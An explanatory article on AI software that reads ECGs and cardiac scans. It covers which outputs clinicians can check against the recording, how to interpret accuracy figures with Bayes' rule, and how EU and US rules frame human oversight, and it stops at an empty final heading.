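# The clinician's role in explaining AI-generated cardiac results to patients and keeping medical decisions under human control

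## AI results in cardiology and how they reach the patient

Artificial intelligence (AI) software now analyses electrocardiograms and ultrasound and CT scans of the heart. The output usually goes to a clinician (a doctor or another health professional), who works out what it means for the patient, explains it and can reject it. How much the clinician can add depends on the output. A cardiologist can check the software's measurement of an artery by measuring it again. Software now also estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year from an electrocardiogram, and nobody can confirm that a patient's risk is high by looking at a tracing that seems normal.

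### What the tests show

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin. The standard version lasts ten seconds and shows the signal from twelve angles, called leads. Clinicians use it to check the heart's rate and rhythm, the time the electrical signal takes to cross the heart, and changes in the shape of the waves that point to a heart attack. It is cheap, and hospitals record it in patients who have come in for quite different reasons, but it does not produce an image of the heart. In Columbia DBMI's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval*, Pierre Elias, a cardiologist who heads the company behind one of the new AI products, recalls that medical schools taught doctors not to expect an ECG to show structural disease, meaning faults in the heart's walls, chambers or valves.

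An echocardiogram is an ultrasound examination that gives moving pictures of the heart. Its best-known measurement is the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, pumps out with each beat. A low value indicates a weak heart. A cardiac CT scan builds cross-sections from X-rays and mainly shows the arteries that feed the heart, including any calcium and fatty plaque in their walls.

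### What the software does with them

Much of the AI software in cardiology takes measurements from scans. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave an early authorization of this kind to a Caption Health program that estimates the ejection fraction from existing ultrasound images. *Aortic Quantitative Analysis Software Cleared by FDA* (Hodson, 2026) describes a program from the Korean company Coreline Soft that outlines the aorta, the body's largest artery, on CT and gives its diameter zone by zone. Another CT product, from HeartFlow, goes beyond measurement and calculates how much a narrowing reduces blood flow.

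Other programs classify recordings into categories that doctors already use. Software from Eko Health, which makes digital stethoscopes that also record an ECG, sorts recordings by whether they show atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Still others draft reports. EchoPrime, a research model from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, produces them from ultrasound video for a cardiologist to review, according to The Next Web's *EchoPrime*.

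The two remaining jobs are newer. One is flagging disease that the test was never meant to reveal. EchoNext, which the FDA (2026) cleared in June, uses an ordinary ECG and basic facts such as age to give a yes or no for structural heart disease. After a yes, it can add up to six more specific flags, including a weak ventricle, a leaking valve and high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. The other job is prediction. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) describes models that identify patients prone to atrial fibrillation from an ECG with a normal rhythm, and others that estimate the chance of death within a year.

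### The old computer reading and the new one

ECG machines have long printed an interpretation on the recording, so a doctor who distrusts "AI" on an ECG has probably worked with computer readings for an entire career. These conventional readings follow rules that people wrote. The program finds the waves, measures their height, width and spacing, and applies fixed criteria. A physician then corrects the result, a step known as an over-read, which matters because the program can be wrong. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz, 2026) cites one study in which the machine misread 39% of ECGs and another in which it reached 73.5% accuracy on a major type of heart attack. These are single studies, and rates will vary with the machines and the patients. The conventional method is still in use. *FDA Clears ECG Arrhythmia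 Analysis Library* (Hodson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FDA cleared a new version of one such signal-analysis library, which manufacturers build into their own devices.

An AI-ECG model has no such list of criteria. Developers give it a very large number of ECGs, each paired with an answer from another source, and adjust it until its outputs match the answers. In the 2019 study that Shaulian and colleagues treat as the start of the field, a team led by Zachi Attia paired the ECGs of more than 44,000 patients with ejection fractions from their echocardiograms. The team did not specify which part of the wave the model should use, so it can detect patterns that doctors never described but cannot provide a rule that a doctor could apply by eye.

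### Checkable and uncheckable results

The over-read works for conventional readings because the physician sees the same evidence that the machine analyzed. This is also true of some AI results. If the software reports atrial fibrillation, the clinician can look at the tracing and see whether the beats come at irregular intervals. A result is checkable if a clinician can confirm or refute it from the same recording or images. If no clinician can, the result is uncheckable, and only another test or the passage of time can settle it.

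| Output | Can a clinician check it on the same recording? | What else can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation on an ECG | Yes, from the spacing and shape of the waves | A longer rhythm recording |
| Ejection fraction measured on an echocardiogram | Yes, by outlining the chamber again | A repeat scan |
| Draft echocardiogram report | Yes, line by line against the video | A second reader |
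| Blood flow calculated from a CT scan | The narrowing yes, the flow figure no | A pressure measurement inside the artery |
| Acute heart attack on an ECG | Sometimes | An X-ray of the arteries with injected dye |
| Low ejection fraction inferred from an ECG | No | An echocardiogram |
| Future atrial fibrillation | No | Months or years of follow-up |
| Risk of death within a year | No | Time |

Ejection fraction appears twice in the table, once measured by software on an ultrasound and once inferred from an ECG. A measured value of 35% has an ordinary margin of error. A low ejection fraction inferred from an ECG is a statistical guess about what the ultrasound would show, and a cardiologist looking at the tracing cannot tell much better than the patient whether it is right.

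There is fairly direct evidence that cardiologists cannot always verify an AI result by looking at the ECG tracing. Shaulian and colleagues describe a model from a group led by Sushravya Raghunath, trained on more than 1.1 million ECGs to predict death within a year. When one patient who died within the year and one who did not were picked at random, the model gave the higher risk to the one who died about 88% of the time. The figure was 85% among ECGs that physicians had read as normal. Cardiologists who then reviewed some of those normal ECGs could not reliably find what the model was responding to. In a related result, EchoNext's developers, quoted in AJMC (2025), found that their model alone did significantly better than cardiologists, "even when given the AI results". If the cardiologists had been able to verify the model's flags on the tracing, one would expect them to have done as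 well as the model.

The classic ECG sign of a heart attack from a blocked artery is a raised segment of the wave, called ST elevation, which any trained reader can see. But according to Powerful Medical, the manufacturer of an AI-ECG product called Queen of Hearts, the ST criteria initially miss up to half of patients with an acute blockage. In those patients, a reader who relies on ST elevation alone will find nothing to confirm the AI result, and waiting is dangerous.

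A follow-up echocardiogram does not always settle whether a positive AI-ECG was a false alarm. In the ejection-fraction research, patients with a positive AI-ECG and a normal echocardiogram were more likely than others to develop a weak heart later. A clinician who sees this combination therefore cannot tell whether the AI result is a false alarm or an early warning.

### What the accuracy figures mean

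When a clinician cannot check an individual result, they have to rely on how the software performed in testing. The main measures are sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom the software flags; specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag; and positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition. A patient who has just heard about a flag wants to know the positive predictive value, but manufacturers tend to advertise sensitivity and specificity.

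In its 2019 test, Attia's model had a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%, so it missed about one in seven weak hearts and raised a false alarm for about one in seven of the others. Viz HCM, an AI-ECG product for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle, often inherited), has a much higher specificity, 99.1%. But FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* gives a positive predictive value of 13.7%, which means that about six in seven flags are false. The value is low because only about two people in a thousand have the disease. The agency accepted this because it judged that follow-up testing carries little risk and that the disease is otherwise hard to find.

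EchoNext shows the reverse. Its specificity for structural heart disease is a modest 75.2% and its sensitivity is 73.7%, but its positive predictive value is 61.6% because more than a third of the patients studied had structural disease. All 102,219 had an echocardiogram within 30 days of the ECG, so a doctor already had some reason to order one. The positive predictive value would be lower in a general clinic. For leaking valves, 42.2% of flags were right in the study, where 16.4% of patients had the condition, but the FDA summary includes an estimate that only 16.0% would be right if one patient in twenty had it. The summary describes the study as retrospective on one page and prospectively enrolled on another, which makes it harder to judge.

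### From the recording to the patient

Suppose a woman has an ECG before a minor operation, and her hospital uses software that checks ECGs for signs of low ejection fraction. A technician places the electrodes. This is the first point where a person can intervene, by repeating a noisy recording or excluding patients for whom the software is unsuitable. EchoNext and Viz HCM, for example, are unsuitable for patients with pacemakers.

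The file then goes to the algorithm, which computes a score, and the software flags the result if the score is above a threshold. No person takes part at this stage. Choosing the threshold is still a medical judgement, since a lower one catches more disease but raises more false alarms. Shaulian and colleagues suggest favouring specificity when screening broadly and sensitivity in patients with symptoms, and they describe a population in which a model's original threshold missed many cases. The clinician at the bedside rarely helps choose the threshold. A yes-or-no product also gives the same flag for a score barely above the threshold as for one far above it.

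The hospital decides where the flag appears. It may be on the ECG report, in the inbox of the electronic health record, on a separate dashboard or, with Viz HCM, in a phone alert. Someone must also decide beforehand who will respond and how soon. Shaulian and colleagues warn that if no one is named to respond, even an accurate model's alerts can be ignored. During the FDA's review of Viz HCM, 15 of 16 clinicians acknowledged the flag in a usability test with an observer in the room.

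The main decision is whether to follow up. In the workflow that Viz submitted to the FDA, the clinician first reviews the patient's existing records. If a recent echocardiogram, for example, shows that follow-up is unnecessary, routine care continues. Otherwise, the clinician examines the patient and orders imaging. The clinician normally decides to tell the patient at this point too, because it is hard to send someone for a heart ultrasound without giving a reason, and the patient can decline it.

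*Building an AI-Enabled Cardiac Care Pathway* (Hodson, 2026) reports a recommendation from Jon Kamerman, a manager at the equipment maker Philips, that the family doctor copy the AI result into the ultrasound order so that the sonographer pays attention to the ejection fraction. This is sensible, but it also means that the sonographer knows what answer to expect before performing the deciding test. The sonographer and the cardiologist who reads the images are the last people who can overturn the AI's flag before it becomes a diagnosis or is dropped.

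In EAGLE, a large trial that randomized groups of primary care clinicians, the AI result reached the doctor through the health record, and the doctor decided whether to order an echocardiogram. New diagnoses of low ejection fraction within 90 days increased. Echocardiogram use rose among flagged patients but changed little overall. It is still unknown whether patients lived longer or better.

Clinicians have these chances to intervene only when the software flags a patient. Viz HCM's sensitivity is 68.4%, so it sends no alert for about three in ten people with the disease, and no clinician gets a chance to disagree. The FDA requires such products to warn that the absence of a finding does not rule out the need for follow-up. The agency's public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, also includes consumer products, such as a hypertension notification feature from Apple and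 an ECG app from Withings. Users of these products see the result first, and a clinician is involved only if the user asks one.

### What is in use at the end of 2026

The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 154 cardiovascular products among the AI devices the FDA has authorized. The true number is probably higher, because the FDA files many heart-imaging programs under radiology, including the ultrasound tools EchoConfidence and Ligence Heart and the CT plaque software from Cleerly. Such measurement products are well established, and HeartFlow's has had clearance since 2014, according to *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory*.

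Recent growth has been in the ECG flags. By September 2025 the FDA's list included programs for low ejection fraction from Anumana, Tempus AI and Bunkerhill Health. In March 2026 Anumana added one for pulmonary hypertension, high pressure in the lung arteries (RegDataLab, *Pulmonary Hypertension Machine Learning-Based Notification Software*). In April it added another for cardiac amyloidosis, a build-up of abnormal protein in the heart muscle (RegDataLab, *Cardiac Amyloidosis Machine Learning-Based Notification Software*). EchoNext followed in June and a Tempus product for pulmonary hypertension in August. In September Powerful Medical (2026) announced US authorization for Queen of Hearts, which already had European approval. Most of the ECG flags belong to a category that the FDA defines as a basis for further testing, without "diagnostic quality output".

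Authorized tools are not necessarily used, and good figures on their use are scarce, but there are signs of it. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays hospitals about $136 for each AI-ECG assessment, according to a company announcement in Hodson's (2026) *HeartSciences Launches New Version of MyoVista Insights with AI-ECG*. Shaulian and colleagues regard detecting low ejection fraction as the application closest to routine care. They are much less sure about mortality estimates, because no standard treatment follows from a high score.

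Clearance guarantees less than patients may assume. It typically rests on diagnostic performance rather than on better outcomes, so *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Ultrasound*, a review from August 2026, treats it as a minimum standard. EchoNext reached the market by the common American route of showing substantial equivalence to an earlier device, Viz HCM. Viz HCM flags one disease and raises a false alarm in about 1% of people without it. The false-alarm rate for EchoNext's main flag is about 25%.

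## What it takes for a clinician to be in control

A clinician can intervene at several points between the ECG and the patient, but this helps little if they cannot tell when they need to. Regulators and manufacturers often describe a person's involvement by their place in the process, but someone can hold that place without being able to stop a mistake.

### Degrees of involvement

*AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, a diagram from the American Medical Informatics Association, sets out the three usual terms for human control of AI. With a human in the loop, a person reviews the AI output before it takes effect, as when a draft echocardiogram report waits for a cardiologist's signature. With a human on the loop, the software acts by itself while a person supervises and intervenes if necessary. For example, a hospital's software might release normal ECG readings straight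 into the record while a cardiologist monitors them and recalls doubtful ones. Under full automation, the human is out of the loop and the software acts without review. An implanted defibrillator works like this, although it follows conventional rules rather than AI. It detects a lethal rhythm and delivers a shock within seconds, and the cardiologist finds out afterwards.

One product can fit two of these descriptions. Viz HCM has a human in the loop for the ECGs it flags and is fully automated for the rest.

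The American Medical Association (AMA) classifies software by how much of the work the machine does. Its classes are in an appendix to the code book that US doctors use for billing. Assistive software detects relevant data without analyzing them or drawing conclusions. Augmentative software analyzes or measures the data and produces something clinically meaningful, such as an ejection fraction. In both classes a physician still has to interpret the output and report on it. Autonomous software reaches its own conclusion without a physician taking part at the time. The AMA divides this class into three levels:

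- At level I, the software offers options, and nothing happens until a physician acts on them.
- At level II, the software starts a diagnostic step or treatment but alerts a physician, who can override it.
- At level III, the software starts treatment, and a physician who disagrees has to take the initiative to contest it.

By these definitions, most ECG flags and ejection fractions that software measures on an ultrasound both look augmentative, even though a physician can check the ejection fraction but not most of the flags. The classes describe who is supposed to interpret the output, but a physician may have very little information to interpret it with.

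### From a signature to effective control

A signature records that a clinician accepted an output, but effective control requires that the clinician could have stopped it if it had been wrong. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and argues that an overseer needs four things to do this: causal power (being able to make a relevant difference), epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation), self-control (being able to choose an action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk). On this account, a person with the first three is also morally responsible for the result. It therefore seems odd to rely on a signature alone, which assigns responsibility to a clinician who may not meet those three conditions.

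Five more practical conditions are easier to work with in a clinic. They are what must be true for the clinician to keep an incorrect AI output from harming the patient.

The clinician needs information that could reveal an error in the AI result, such as the recording, earlier tests, the patient's symptoms and how accurate the software has been in similar patients. Sterz and colleagues say the clinician's knowledge must be sufficient for the task but need not be perfect.

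Clinicians can't use information they aren't competent to interpret. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because it affects control through the other conditions, but in medicine it should be listed separately, since a cardiologist can learn far more from the same tracing than a dermatologist can. Competence also includes knowing the software's typical mistakes.

The clinician also needs enough time to take in the evidence, and a few seconds may not be enough. They must be able to pay attention during that time as well. A job can be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, which Sterz and colleagues count as a loss of self-control.

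Clinicians have authority over the software if they are allowed to reject its output. A hospital can grant this authority formally and still discourage clinicians from using it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that if clinicians have to file a report each time they override the software, some will let an output stand because they doubt they could justify rejecting it.

Finally, a clinician who overrules the AI must be able to change what happens to the patient. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to work, such as a broken stop button or an intervention that the workplace ignores by default. Even a physician with full authority has no power over a treatment if the correction arrives after it is given.

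These conditions may affect each other. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw drones. Participants without a meaningful choice unsurprisingly felt less causally connected to a crash, but they also felt less knowledgeable. This is weak evidence about doctors, but clinicians may also feel less well informed if their hospital makes it pointless to reject an AI result.

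The table applies the five conditions to three cases.

| Condition | Cardiologist correcting a rhythm label | Family doctor approving a low-ejection-fraction flag | Reader signing a long queue of drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Yes, on the tracing | Records and test statistics, but nothing on the tracing | Yes, on the video |
| Competence | Yes | Enough to choose follow-up, not to check the flag | Yes |
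| Time | Usually | Yes, but more of it would not help | No |
| Authority | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power to change the outcome | If the correction comes before treatment | Over the follow-up | Until the report goes out |

### The over-read as an early version

Cardiologists were acting as humans in the loop long before anyone used the phrase for AI. When computer readings of heart rhythm arrived in the mid-1970s, physicians checked them. NewYork-Presbyterian (2005) said in a statement that an attending cardiologist had checked every computer ECG reading at the hospital for more than 25 years. In a study of 4,297 consecutive recordings from the hospital, 13.2% of the computer's rhythm statements needed revision, and the software labelled 10% of the abnormal rhythms as normal. Paul Kligfield, the study's senior author, concluded that physician checking "remains mandatory".

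Nearly half of the wrong statements concerned just 343 patients with pacemakers, mainly because the program failed to recognize the very small signals of modern pacemakers. Without these patients, the revision rate fell to 7.8%. A cardiologist who knew about this weakness could take more care with pacemaker patients, but that depends more on knowledge of the program than on knowledge of cardiology.

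The over-read easily meets most of the conditions, because the cardiologist has the tracing, the training to read it and the right to rewrite the label. Its weakness is timing. Kligfield warned that a wrong rhythm diagnosis could delay blood thinners or lead to the wrong treatment. If an emergency doctor has already acted on the label, a later over-read corrects the record but does not undo the treatment. The study also treated the agreement of two cardiologists as the correct diagnosis, so it could not detect mistakes that both of them made. Its figures come from software more than twenty years old, but the reason the check can work has not changed.

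### A flag that the doctor cannot check

Suppose a family doctor receives a low-ejection-fraction flag for a patient whose ECG looks normal, and clicks a button to approve it. It is unclear what the doctor has approved. They can order an echocardiogram or decide against one, perhaps because the patient is too ill to benefit from another diagnosis. The doctor therefore has control over the follow-up, but not over whether the flag is correct.

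*Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* (Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom, 2026) reports interviews with 12 physicians in Stockholm about AI-ECG. One of them wanted its output to work like a laboratory result. It would appear in the physician's inbox and count as valid only after the physician had weighed it against the rest of the clinical picture and signed it. The same physician thought that whoever signed should be responsible for a wrong diagnosis. None of the 12 had used AI-ECG when they were interviewed in early 2024, so they were describing what they expected.

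Doctors sign blood results that they cannot recompute. A doctor who acts on a troponin level, a blood marker of damage to the heart muscle, trusts the laboratory to have calibrated its equipment and checked its own work. The laboratory is responsible for the result, and the doctor is responsible for the response to it. For AI-ECG to work the same way, someone has to check the system and take responsibility for its results, as the laboratory does. Otherwise, as Allgårdh and colleagues warn, physicians may become formally responsible for information that they can hardly verify.

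*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which people monitor performance over many cases and change or retrain the system. It adds compliance oversight, in which officers enforce regulations and contracts. For low-ejection-fraction flags, a hospital can provide systemic oversight that a family doctor cannot, by comparing a year of flags with the echocardiograms that followed to see whether the share of correct flags is falling. The doctor still cannot tell from this comparison whether an individual patient's flag is correct, and the hospital learns little about missed cases unless it also checks echocardiograms from patients without a flag.

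### A queue of drafts

Unlike the family doctor, a clinician reviewing a long queue of draft echocardiogram reports has the video and knows how to interpret it. The clinician could in principle see the software's mistakes, but there is too much to look at.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check them all, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases or looking for the system's known weaknesses. The workshops did not measure how many errors a cardiologist would miss, but clinicians can face similar time pressure. A clinician with sixty drafts to check in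 an hour would have one minute for each, and a single echocardiogram can contain dozens of video clips.

Better software can make this worse. Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system rarely fails, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks, and that they can learn to be careless after a long run without bad consequences.

One remedy is to let software select the drafts that need a full review, which Sterz and colleagues list among the features that can help an overseer. If a reader signs the remaining drafts without opening the video, the hospital has automated those reports and should say so openly, because the signature hides it.

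### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act turns parts of this into legal duties. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the rule on human oversight, requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The manufacturer must enable the people in charge of oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

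- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

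The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organization using the AI system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Together the two articles cover information, competence, authority and at least some power over the outcome. Neither passage mentions time, unless "support" includes it, so a hospital could give a reader all five abilities and still assign them sixty drafts an hour to review. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, makes the related criticism that the Act concentrates on manufacturers and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. The family doctor's problem also remains, because the right to override a low-ejection-fraction flag is easy to build into software but gives the doctor no grounds for using it.

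None of this binds manufacturers of cardiac devices yet. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the high-risk rules for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, an AI medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, which is true of the vast majority. Industry groups wanted device law alone to govern these products, and the European Parliament proposed moving them to a part of the Act with far fewer direct duties. The final amendments, which took effect in July 2026, moved only machinery to that part.

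The duties could still shrink before then, because the amendments allow the European Commission to limit several of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies. In December 2025, it had also proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI. The Act will cover products already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the 2028 date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An AI-ECG product already on sale in Europe, such as Queen of Hearts, could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years if its design stays much the same.

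### The American exemption for reviewable software

US law also uses the clinician's ability to review a recommendation to decide whether software counts as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted decision software that meets four criteria. The software must not analyze a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a measuring device. It must work with medical information, such as diagnoses and test results. It must support a health professional or give them recommendations. The professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

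The independent-review criterion comes close to a legal definition of effective control. The FDA gives its current interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the consultancy Innolitics has transcribed in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The FDA recommends that developers state the intended use and required inputs, describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and show what is unknown about the individual patient. The guidance also covers time, which the European articles do not mention. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the criterion because the professional is unlikely to have enough time for an independent review.

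The FDA regards an ECG waveform as a pattern, so AI-ECG software that detects arrhythmias or structural abnormalities is a device, no matter how well its output is explained. The same applies to software that takes measurements from an ultrasound or CT image. The classification is the same whether the software produces a rhythm label that any cardiologist can check or a mortality score that no one can check. By contrast, a program can qualify as non-device software if it starts from a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a patient's report and ranks the treatment options.

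It makes some sense that the law leaves more of the checking to clinicians when software works from facts they can read. When software works from raw signals, the FDA reviews the product first, which covers some of the checking a clinician cannot do at the bedside. But the FDA evaluates how the product performs across many patients, and the clinician still has to decide what to do for each one.

The FDA issued revised guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. Cooley describes the revision as incremental. The clearest change, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, is that the FDA is more relaxed about software that gives a single recommendation. The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software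 meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a program that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the program remains under FDA oversight if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. According to the National Law Review, the agency also removed most of the wording under which time-critical software automatically failed the recommendation criterion, and now considers urgency when assessing whether clinicians can independently review a recommendation.

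ECG and imaging software is still regulated under these changes. For a risk calculator that uses ordinary clinical data, the changes give more responsibility to the doctor, who may see one figure from a program that the FDA has not reviewed.

### Whether a human check is a false safeguard

Some researchers doubt that human oversight is reliable enough for these laws to depend on it. Sterz and colleagues, who are more hopeful, summarize the objections. People accept wrong outputs and override correct ones, and remedies such as training and confidence scores have had inconsistent effects. It is also awkward that hospitals buy diagnostic AI partly because it may do better than doctors, then ask the same doctors to catch its mistakes. In the EchoNext comparison, cardiologists who had seen the AI results still did worse than the model alone, so giving them the final decision on the ECG would have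 lowered accuracy.

Weak human review can itself cause harm. A hospital may accept imperfect software because a doctor will review every output. If the doctor cannot detect the errors, patients would have been safer had the hospital rejected it. Gaube and colleagues describe this as an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility but not the means to prevent harm.

Many of these failures have causes that designers and managers can change. Readers can record their own opinion before they see the AI output, which should protect them from its influence. Requiring people to think about a case first seems to help somewhat, although they like the system less. Trainers can show readers typical errors in advance. Software can also produce a short set of answers that very likely includes the correct one. It can then act alone if the set contains only one answer, and otherwise ask a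 person to choose. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which restricting people's choices to such a set improved accuracy on certain tasks.

This approach works well for rhythm labels and draft reports, where the reader has an independent view worth recording. It helps little with a low-ejection-fraction flag that the reader cannot check. For those flags, effort is better spent on quick access to echocardiograms and on a hospital team that tracks how often the flags are right.

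The critics also want evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone requires them to. For draft reports, a hospital could collect this evidence fairly cheaply by slipping a few drafts with known errors into the queue and counting how many the readers correct, while keeping the planted drafts out of patients' records.

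## Turning a device's output into a finding about one patient

A family doctor who can't confirm a low-ejection-fraction flag by reading the ECG tracing can still work out what it means for the patient. According to the FDA summary for Anumana's low-ejection-fraction software, each ECG produces one of three results, "Low LVEF Detected", "Low LVEF Not Detected" or "Error". Low LVEF means a left ventricular ejection fraction of 40% or less. The doctor can't act on "detected" alone, because it can mean a one-in-ten chance of low LVEF in one patient and a better than even chance in another.

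### Interpreting, repeating and re-reading

A doctor who copies "low ejection fraction detected" into the notes has only repeated the device's output. A doctor who re-reads the recording forms an independent view of it, as a cardiologist does in an over-read. To interpret the output, the doctor combines it with what they know about the patient and judges how likely the condition is and what to do about it.

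Re-reading a recording is most useful when the doctor can check the device's result against it. In *Downsides of Detecting Atrial Fibrillation in Asymptomatic Patients*, Mandrola and Foy (2019) list the usual causes of false atrial fibrillation readings: extra heartbeats, another fast rhythm and, most often, unrecognized noise in the recording. A doctor can look for all of these on the tracing. When a device flags a low ejection fraction, re-reading mainly shows whether the recording is clean and whether the patient has a pacemaker. Almost everything else the doctor can add comes from interpreting the result.

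Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 UK clinicians for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*. Most distrusted conventional computer readings, partly because the readings lack context. One junior doctor recalled being "terrified" by an ECG with "STEMI" printed at the top, the abbreviation for a heart attack with ST elevation, because the doctor could not see one on the tracing. The clinicians disagreed about whether future AI should name conditions or only point out abnormalities. "STEMI" reads like a conclusion about the patient, even though the software has only analyzed the tracing, while "ST elevation" describes the tracing and leaves the doctor to decide what caused it.

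### What the doctor can add

Anumana's software analyzes ten seconds of a single ECG. *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* (Carter, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) confirms that no other clinical data enter the model. The doctor therefore has a good deal to add, starting with the reason for the ECG. A patient who came in breathless is more likely to have a weak heart than one who came for a routine check.

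A patient's history and medications also affect what a flag means. The FDA cleared the software for adults at risk of heart failure, such as people who have had a heart attack, take drugs that can damage the heart or have recently given birth. If a patient has no such risk, the doctor should ask whether the hospital ought to have run the software on that ECG. Earlier tests can matter even more, since a normal echocardiogram from last month makes a flag much less worrying.

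The software does part of the quality check on each recording. In the validation study, 2,040 of 16,000 records failed the software's checks, most of them because of a filter setting on the ECG machine. But a clean recording from misplaced electrodes might still pass, and Allgårdh and colleagues list electrode misplacement, drug effects and other illnesses among the things developers should test.

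The doctor also needs to know how the software performed in similar patients. Carter and colleagues tested it on patients from four US health systems and found no clear differences in performance by sex, race or make of ECG machine. Its sensitivity was low in people under 40, so it misses a larger share of weak hearts in that group. Its specificity was lower in the oldest patients. It was also less accurate in people with a history of heart failure or a heart attack, where it raised more false alarms. The study excluded patients with paced rhythms, so the doctor can't use it to judge the software's accuracy for them.

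### One flag, two patients

Consider again the woman who has an ECG before a minor operation. She feels well and has no known heart disease, but the software flags her for low ejection fraction. Suppose the software's sensitivity and specificity are both 85%, close to the 84.5% and 83.6% that Carter and colleagues measured.

The doctor also needs a starting figure, the share of people like the patient who have a weak heart. Thao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, put low ejection fraction without symptoms at 1.4% to 2.2% of the general population, so 2% is a reasonable starting figure. By comparison, a breathless patient might come from a group in which 20% have a weak heart.

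| Out of 1,000 people | 2% have a weak heart | 20% have a weak heart |
|---|---|---|
| Have a weak heart | 20 | 200 |
| Flagged correctly | 17 | 170 |
| Missed | 3 | 30 |
| Do not have a weak heart | 980 | 800 |
| Flagged wrongly | 147 | 120 |
| All flagged | 164 | 290 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 10% | About 59% |

The calculation in the table is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a condition after a test result:

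positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

For the woman, this is (0.85 × 0.02) ÷ (0.85 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.98), or 0.017 ÷ 0.164, which is about 10%.

The rule is easier to use with odds. A flag multiplies the odds of a weak heart by the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7. The woman's odds rise from 1 to 49 to about 1 to 9, and the breathless patient's from 1 to 4 to about 1.4 to 1. The flag is equally strong evidence in both cases, so the final odds differ only because of what the doctor knew beforehand.

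The starting figure is often uncertain. Carter and colleagues cite an estimate that 7.3% of the general population has a weakly pumping left ventricle from any cause, with or without symptoms. If the woman's doctor started from 7.3%, the answer would be 31% rather than 10%. The 20% for breathless patients is fairly high. Elhassan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *N-terminal Pro-B-Type Natriuretic Peptide (NT-proBNP) Versus Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography*, review one group of breathless emergency patients in which about 10% had a weak heart and a small emergency group in which 20% did. Starting from 10%, a flag would be right about 39% of the time.

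Real results follow the same pattern. In the study by Carter and colleagues, 7.9% of patients had a low ejection fraction and 30.5% of flags were correct. In a Korean emergency department where 11.7% of patients had a low ejection fraction, 41.5% of flags were correct. The review *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* gives 4.9% to 6.9% for outpatients, even lower than the woman's 10%.

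In EAGLE, the trial in primary care, about 22% of the flagged patients who got an echocardiogram had a low ejection fraction. That is more than the example predicts, but the software flagged only 6% of patients in the trial, compared with 16% in the example, so it must have raised fewer false alarms. About half of the flagged patients never had the scan, so the share among all flagged patients is unknown.

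To use Bayes' rule this way, doctors need the sensitivity and specificity for patients like theirs, but Carter and colleagues found that these vary with age and history. The 10% and 59% are accurate enough for choosing a next step, but not for quoting to a decimal place.

### The next step

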